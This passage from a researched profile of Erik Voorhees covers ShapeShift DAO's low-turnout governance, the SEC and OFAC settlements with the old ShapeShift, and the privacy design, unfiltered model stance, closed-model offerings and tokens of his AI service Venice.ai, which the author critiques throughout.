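But few of them use it. The January budget vote drew 52 million FOX, about 5% of the supply, which was a high turnout for the DAO. The 5% that Voorhees planned to hold would be 50 million votes, nearly as many as everyone cast that week. That stake is much smaller than the third he once owned, but with turnout this low it could decide almost any vote. These figures don't show whether he still has those tokens or votes with them.

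In April, some of the money that hackers had stolen from several DeFi projects passed through ShapeShift's app, earning the DAO $150,681 in fees, about five times its usual monthly revenue. ShapeShift DAO's *[SCP-216] Defi Unites* (2026) proposed giving the fees to the communities that had lost money. In a vote held in late May and early June, 84% of the votes cast were in favor, but the proposal failed because holders voted with only 2.8 million FOX and the rules required 4 million. The fees therefore stayed in the DAO's treasury. The company had also earned fees from stolen coins before 2018.

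The work now depends on very few people. In March, voters gave preliminary approval to ShapeShift DAO's *SCP-212* (2026), which cut the engineering team from five full-time engineers to one, plus a colleague working about 15% of the time. Only those two people are in charge of the code. In June, ShapeShift DAO's *SCP-217 (Amendment): Engineering Workstream Contributor Addition* (2026) added a part-time contributor, paid only in FOX, to find partners and promote the service. The proposal was meant to benefit from a planned link with Venice, Voorhees's AI company. It followed an unsuccessful first vote, which a couple of supporters had missed because they were out of town without their wallets. That two absences were worth mentioning suggests that far fewer than hundreds of thousands of people really control the organization.

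It is fair to call the DAO's rules decentralized, since anyone can buy FOX and no chief executive can overrule a vote. In practice, though, a small group makes the decisions and an even smaller one keeps the software running.

### The settlements with the SEC and the Treasury

On 5 March 2024 the SEC found that the old company had acted as an unregistered securities dealer during its years as a counterparty. US law defines a securities dealer as someone in the business of buying and selling securities for their own account, and requires dealers to register with the SEC. ShapeShift had traded for its own account, and the SEC found that some of its 79 or more coins had been securities under the same "investment contract" test it had applied to Salt Lending. The SEC (2024) announced that the company had agreed to pay $275,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

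Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. Their statement, *On Today's Episode of As the Crypto World Turns*, includes a mock script in which a company tries to register as a dealer. The SEC tells the company that it cannot register unless it knows which of its tokens are securities, then refuses to help it find out. The commissioners objected that the order did not name any token that was a security or explain how the SEC had decided, and that nobody had alleged any harm to customers.

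The complaint about names is strong, because a company cannot follow a rule if it cannot tell what the rule covers. The SEC could have named at least one candidate, Salt's token, which was the subject of its 2020 case. Yousaf and colleagues recorded 258 automated trades on ShapeShift from bitcoin into that token. Naming it still would not have settled the matter, because ShapeShift was only reselling Salt's tokens, and the dissenters said the SEC had never made clear whether a token is still a security when someone resells it.

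The Treasury had a stronger case. On 22 September 2025 its sanctions office, OFAC (2025), announced that ShapeShift would pay $750,000 over 17,183 trades with users in four countries under US sanctions. Iran accounted for 16,839 of them, Syria for 272, Cuba for 39 and Sudan for 33. The trades took place between December 2016 and October 2018 and were worth $12.6 million, an average of about $730.

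ShapeShift was a Swiss company, but it ran its business from Denver, so OFAC treated it as American. It was the sole counterparty to its customers' trades, which meant it had sold coins directly to people in countries under U.S. sanctions. It had at least some of these customers' IP addresses, which indicate roughly where a user is, but it had no system for screening them until OFAC sent it a subpoena.

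Privacy is not much of an excuse for this, because a website can block internet addresses from Iran without asking anyone's name. Coinapult was already doing so by 2014. ShapeShift did not try such a block, though determined users can get around one. Voorhees had told CoinDesk in 2021, "I will bend rules, but I'm not going to break clear laws," and the ban on trading with Iran was much clearer than the SEC's test for tokens. Someone who shares his view of sanctions may still think the trades were not wrong.

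Under OFAC's guidelines, the base penalty was $39.5 million, and ShapeShift paid about 2% of that. The office judged the case "non-egregious" and gave the company credit for cooperating, improving its controls and having a clean record over the previous five years. It also considered that ShapeShift had closed and had little money left.

Neither agency ruled on the DAO. The SEC's order covered only ShapeShift's dealing before early 2021, and OFAC dealt only with trades that ended in 2018. Voorhees's claim that financial regulations do not apply to the new ShapeShift is therefore untested. The claim is plausible for the dealer rule, because the DAO does not trade with customers from its own stock of coins. It is weaker for sanctions, which also forbid Americans to provide services to people in certain countries, because an app that earns fees on trades may well be providing a service. A regulator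 bringing a case would first have to decide whom to charge, since Voorhees said in 2021 that the DAO would not register anywhere.

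## Venice.ai: private and uncensored AI

Voorhees handed ShapeShift to its token holders in 2021. In an email quoted in DL News' *Former Circle policy VP joins Bitcoiner Erik Voorhees in new AI venture*, he wrote that an AI service called Venice had been his "entire priority" since the fall of 2023. He launched it on 10 May 2024. He was its chief executive and only investor, and it had six employees, according to The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice* (2024).

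Venice works much like ChatGPT, in that users type a prompt and get back text or an image. But Voorhees built it on open models, which anyone with the hardware can run because their developers publish the trained parameters. He told DL News that governments were about to regulate and license AI, that this would be "detrimental to civilisational progress", and that open-source software running on decentralized systems was the only solution. He had recommended Bitcoin in 2012 for much the same reason.

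### The separation of mind and state

Voorhees published an essay with the launch, "The Separation of Mind and State", which extends his argument about money. He restated the essay's argument in an interview with Chris (2025), in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*. He begins by arguing that central powers have always tried to capture whatever a society is built on. He places language between his familiar examples of religion and money. The cypherpunks, activists who promoted encryption, tried to free language from state control in the 1990s.

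His next premise is that machine intelligence is a new form of mind and will be just as fundamental. He concludes that people who reject monopolies over religion, speech and money should also reject one over intelligence. "What of monopoly control over mind?" the essay asks, as quoted by Bhuyan (2025), in *Why this Crypto OG Left Bitcoin to Start an AI Project?*

The monopolists he has in mind are mostly companies. Axios (2024) quoted the essay's complaint about the "weird, creepy, paternalistic censorship" in the leading AI apps. On a 2024 Unchained podcast, Voorhees and his chief operating officer, Teana Baker-Taylor, said that stored conversations are "honeypots" for hackers, and that a company might censor its models to please the Chinese government and gain access to the Chinese market.

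But AI companies lack the power that rulers had to punish people for leaving the official church. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's refusals can switch to Venice. Voorhees's worry about licensing partly answers this objection, because users could no longer leave if governments let only a few approved companies offer AI. Governments can also demand any conversations a company has stored. These are good arguments against licensing and against keeping records.

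They are much weaker against filters a company chooses for itself. The separation of church and state left each church free to set its own doctrine. By the same reasoning, an AI company should be free to decide which requests to refuse, and people who disagree should be free to build a rival. Voorhees did that with Venice.ai, which fits the analogy better than his talk of monopoly does.

When Chris pointed out that filters can also prevent harm, Voorhees replied that no exchange with a machine can be unethical "because there is no victim". He accepted that people might later do harm with what a model had written, but thought this was no more a reason to restrict models than to restrict pencils. He said of people concerned about safety at the expense of free speech that "we don't care to address them".

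The pencil is a poor comparison because a model can supply knowledge and skill that its user lacks, and can produce convincing lies faster than any person. Some content also has a victim as soon as it is made, such as a sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it. Voorhees is right that a filter cannot detect a user's intentions and will sometimes refuse a novelist or a nurse. That is a reason to filter less, or more carefully, but it doesn't show that no conversation with a model can be wrong.

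### One request in 2024

Voorhees promised that Venice would be private, meaning it would not keep people's conversations; uncensored, meaning it would not filter the answers; and permissionless, meaning anyone could use it without approval. A service can keep one of these promises and break another, for example by answering every question while recording all of them.

In 2024, a Venice user's browser saved conversations on the user's own computer, and Venice kept no copy. When the user asked a question, the browser sent it over an encrypted connection to Venice's proxy, a server that passes messages on. The proxy forwarded the text, without the user's identity, to a processor that Venice rented from an outside company. An open model running there wrote the answer, which came back by the same route. Venice then erased the question and answer from the processor's memory.

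Venice applies ShapeShift's idea to text. Hackers who break in should find no archive of old conversations, and the same design protects against a court order for past chats.

Venice could still read questions as they passed through. The connection was encrypted only between one machine and the next, so both the proxy and the rented processor had the text in readable form. The processor needed it that way because an ordinary model cannot process encrypted text. The Block reported at the launch that Venice used end-to-end encryption, which normally means that only the sender and recipient can read a message. Ordinary requests to Venice do not meet that standard, because Venice explains in its developer guide that they reach its system as plain text.

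Users had to trust Venice and its suppliers not to record anything, because they had no way to check that no logs existed. Gamblers at SatoshiDICE had been able to check each bet themselves.

Voorhees told Chris that Venice had its users' email and IP addresses, though he pointed out that both can easily be pseudonymous. Aquino (2026) writes in *Restructure docs*, a proposed revision of Venice's documentation, that even people without an account reveal their IP address, time zone and browser type. Venice also logs events such as signing in or deleting a chat, and shares some of them with an outside email service. Aquino suggests using a VPN, which hides the IP address, and a disposable email address.

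### The encrypted modes of March 2026

In March 2026 Venice added two modes that rely less on trust. In the talk transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *Venice Verifiable Privacy* (2026), its head of communications introduced them as part of building AI that "doesn't or can't spy on its users". The 2024 design offered only the assurance that Venice doesn't spy on users, not that it can't.

Both modes use a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can issue an attestation, which is a signed certificate of exactly which code is running inside. In the simpler mode, the model runs in an enclave, but the question still passes through Venice's proxy as plain text.

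The end-to-end encrypted mode closes that gap. The user's software first requests the attestation and checks it, then encrypts the question so that only the enclave can decrypt it. Venice passes on the encrypted text but cannot read it. The enclave encrypts the answer in the same way.

Venice now has four levels of privacy, which Venice's *Privacy* describes:

| Mode | Who can read the text | What the user relies on |
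|---|---|---|
| Anonymized | Venice's proxy and the outside AI company | Venice hiding the user's identity, and the AI company's own rules on keeping data |
| Private | Venice's proxy and the computer running the model | Venice's word, and contracts that forbid keeping the text |
| TEE | Venice's proxy and the code in the enclave | The same for the proxy, plus the hardware |
| End-to-end encrypted | Only the code in the enclave | The hardware, and software that checks it properly |

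In the strongest mode, web search, memory and some other features stop working because they need readable text outside the enclave. Venice's partner NEAR AI (2026), which supplied the technology, announced private text and image models, but the enclave modes cover only text, according to Venice's developer guide.

Enclaves can fail too. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes several weaknesses that compromised privacy in a similar system at WhatsApp. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed them before launch. The firm concluded that anything the attestation leaves out, and any check the software skips, can let an attacker in.

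*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use the secrets. OpenRouter, which distributes prompts among many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs only enclaves. The disconnection does not show that anyone broke into an enclave, since a secret can also leak before it enters one or after it leaves.

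Even so, the new modes are a real improvement. Users of the end-to-end mode no longer have to trust Voorhees's claim that Venice isn't reading their conversations. But Venice may not have this advantage for long. Miller notes that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and that Anthropic has published a paper on the subject.

### The models Venice was never going to offer

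In 2024 Voorhees said Venice would never offer models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it began offering them the next year. In its December 2025 change log, Venice (2025) announced Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and called itself a "one-stop-shop for accessing cutting-edge AI". By 2026 it reportedly had more than 200 models, both open and closed.

Venice forwards the text of each Claude or GPT prompt to the company that owns the model, without the user's name, IP address or account details. It does not host these models itself, although the headline of its change log was "Venice Now Hosts All Leading Frontier Models". The model's owner treats Venice as its customer and receives requests from many users under that one name. This hides who is asking fairly well, but it does not protect a user who pastes in her own medical records.

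The outside company may also keep the text. Aquino lists the retention periods as of early 2026: up to 30 days at Anthropic and OpenAI, 30 at xAI, 55 at Google and 90 at the Chinese company MiniMax. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, had not documented its policy. Anthropic has since required businesses that use its Fable 5 model to accept 30-day retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Venice offers Fable 5, so Anthropic presumably keeps Venice users' prompts to that model for 30 days.

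*Venice AI*, a guide for users of OpenClaw, a separate AI agent program, lists 16 models. Ten are private, including the open models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 and Venice's own "Venice Uncensored". The other six are only anonymized, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is harder to classify. OpenClaw's introduction groups Grok with the models that Venice reaches through a proxy, but its table lists Grok 4.5 as private. Venice defines "private" as a promise that nobody keeps the text, which could cover a model that another company runs. Text sent to a "private" model may therefore not stay on Venice's own machines.

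The closed models also come with their makers' filters, which Venice cannot remove. Venice has more control over the open models. Voorhees told Chris that Venice tests them for censorship before adding them, and that some fail. Bhuyan reports that Voorhees also gave an assurance that no data goes to the Chinese government when people use the Chinese model DeepSeek through Venice. The assurance covers privacy, but running a model on a different computer does not change the answers its developer trained it to give.

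Voorhees broke a clear promise, but he did so by adding options, and nobody has to use Claude. Venice still offers its private models and labels them as such. But its slogan, "private and uncensored", now describes only part of what it sells, and its best-known models are neither private nor uncensored.

Critics of Venice's missing filters worry mainly about misuse. Bhuyan lists this risk among the company's controversies, along with Voorhees's answer that tools are neutral and censorship is a slippery slope. The privacy design makes misuse harder to manage, because a company that keeps no conversations cannot search them later for signs of fraud or abuse. Axios reports that OpenAI is testing a compromise with its business customers. Its system looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, without the company keeping the text.

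Venice accepts some limits where other people are affected. Its December 2025 change log mentions a filter for mature content, moderated posts in its public feed and a button for muting other users. These limits are consistent with Voorhees's view, which concerns what a person does alone with a machine.

### Permission and the company in the middle

Venice largely kept the promise of open access for ordinary users. "You can use Venice even without an account," Voorhees said in a 2024 profile republished by Cryptonewz. Users can also pay in cryptocurrency. But unlike Bitcoin, Venice depends on a single company, registered in Wyoming, where a court could order it to change its service or close.

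Baker-Taylor told DL News that Venice had no regulatory concerns because "we're just a front end" to open models. Voorhees had defended DeFi websites on similar grounds. The description already understated Venice's role in 2024, when the company chose the models, arranged the processors and sold subscriptions. It is even less accurate now that Venice has a model under its own name.

When Venice launched, Voorhees planned to use Morpheus, a network that pays people in cryptocurrency to run AI models on their computers. He hoped this would make Venice less dependent on any one supplier. Closed models have since made Venice more dependent on other companies, because Anthropic or OpenAI could cut it off at any time, just as BitInstant's banks could cut off BitInstant.

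The open models are the most permissionless part of the system. Venice is for people who don't have a computer powerful enough to run them at home, but anyone who does can download a model and use it without a proxy, an account or a company to trust.

### VVV, DIEM and the first outside investors

In January 2025 Venice issued a token, VVV, on Base, a blockchain network built by the exchange Coinbase. Bhuyan reports that Venice gave away half of the 100 million tokens in an airdrop. A quarter of the supply went to more than 100,000 early users, and another quarter to AI agents and related projects on Base. Venice's treasury held 35%.

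Holders who stake VVV, meaning that they lock it up, get a matching share of the capacity of Venice's API, which developers use to connect their programs to Venice. Someone who stakes 1% of the tokens can use 1% of the capacity without paying for each request, and also earns a yield. Voorhees told Chris that this made the marginal cost of using AI "negative".

That is true only after someone has the tokens. Soon after the launch, they traded at about $16 each, or about $1.6 billion for the full supply, so 1% of the capacity would have cost $16 million. Anyone who bought at that price was paying for computing and also betting on the token's price. Early users received a quarter of the supply without having to buy it, at most 250 tokens each on average, worth about $4,000 at $16 a token.

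A percentage of capacity is also hard to budget for, because it depends on how much capacity Venice has. A later token, DIEM, is simpler because each one gives its holder $1 of API credit a day. Unused credit does not carry over. That is up to $365 of credit a year for as long as Venice honors it, so the value of a DIEM depends mostly on how long people expect the company to last. Although the token is on a blockchain, Venice records the credit in its own accounts. In December 2025 the company fixed a bug that had limited some users to half of their DIEM balance.

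The SEC's five-year bar on Voorhees had ended well before either token appeared. Unlike the shares he sold in SatoshiDICE, VVV is not a claim on a business. He told Chris that VVV "simply provides access" to Venice's models, but it also pays a yield and trades at a changing price, so it will attract people who have no interest in the models.

In 2024 Voorhees said that Venice had "no need for external funding". In July 2026 it raised $65 million in a round led by Dragonfly, a cryptocurrency investment firm, at a reported valuation of $1 billion. The investors' reported stake was 8.98%, but $65 million would buy only 6.5% at that valuation, and the difference is unexplained. If they paid $65 million for the whole 8.98%, they valued Venice at about $724 million.
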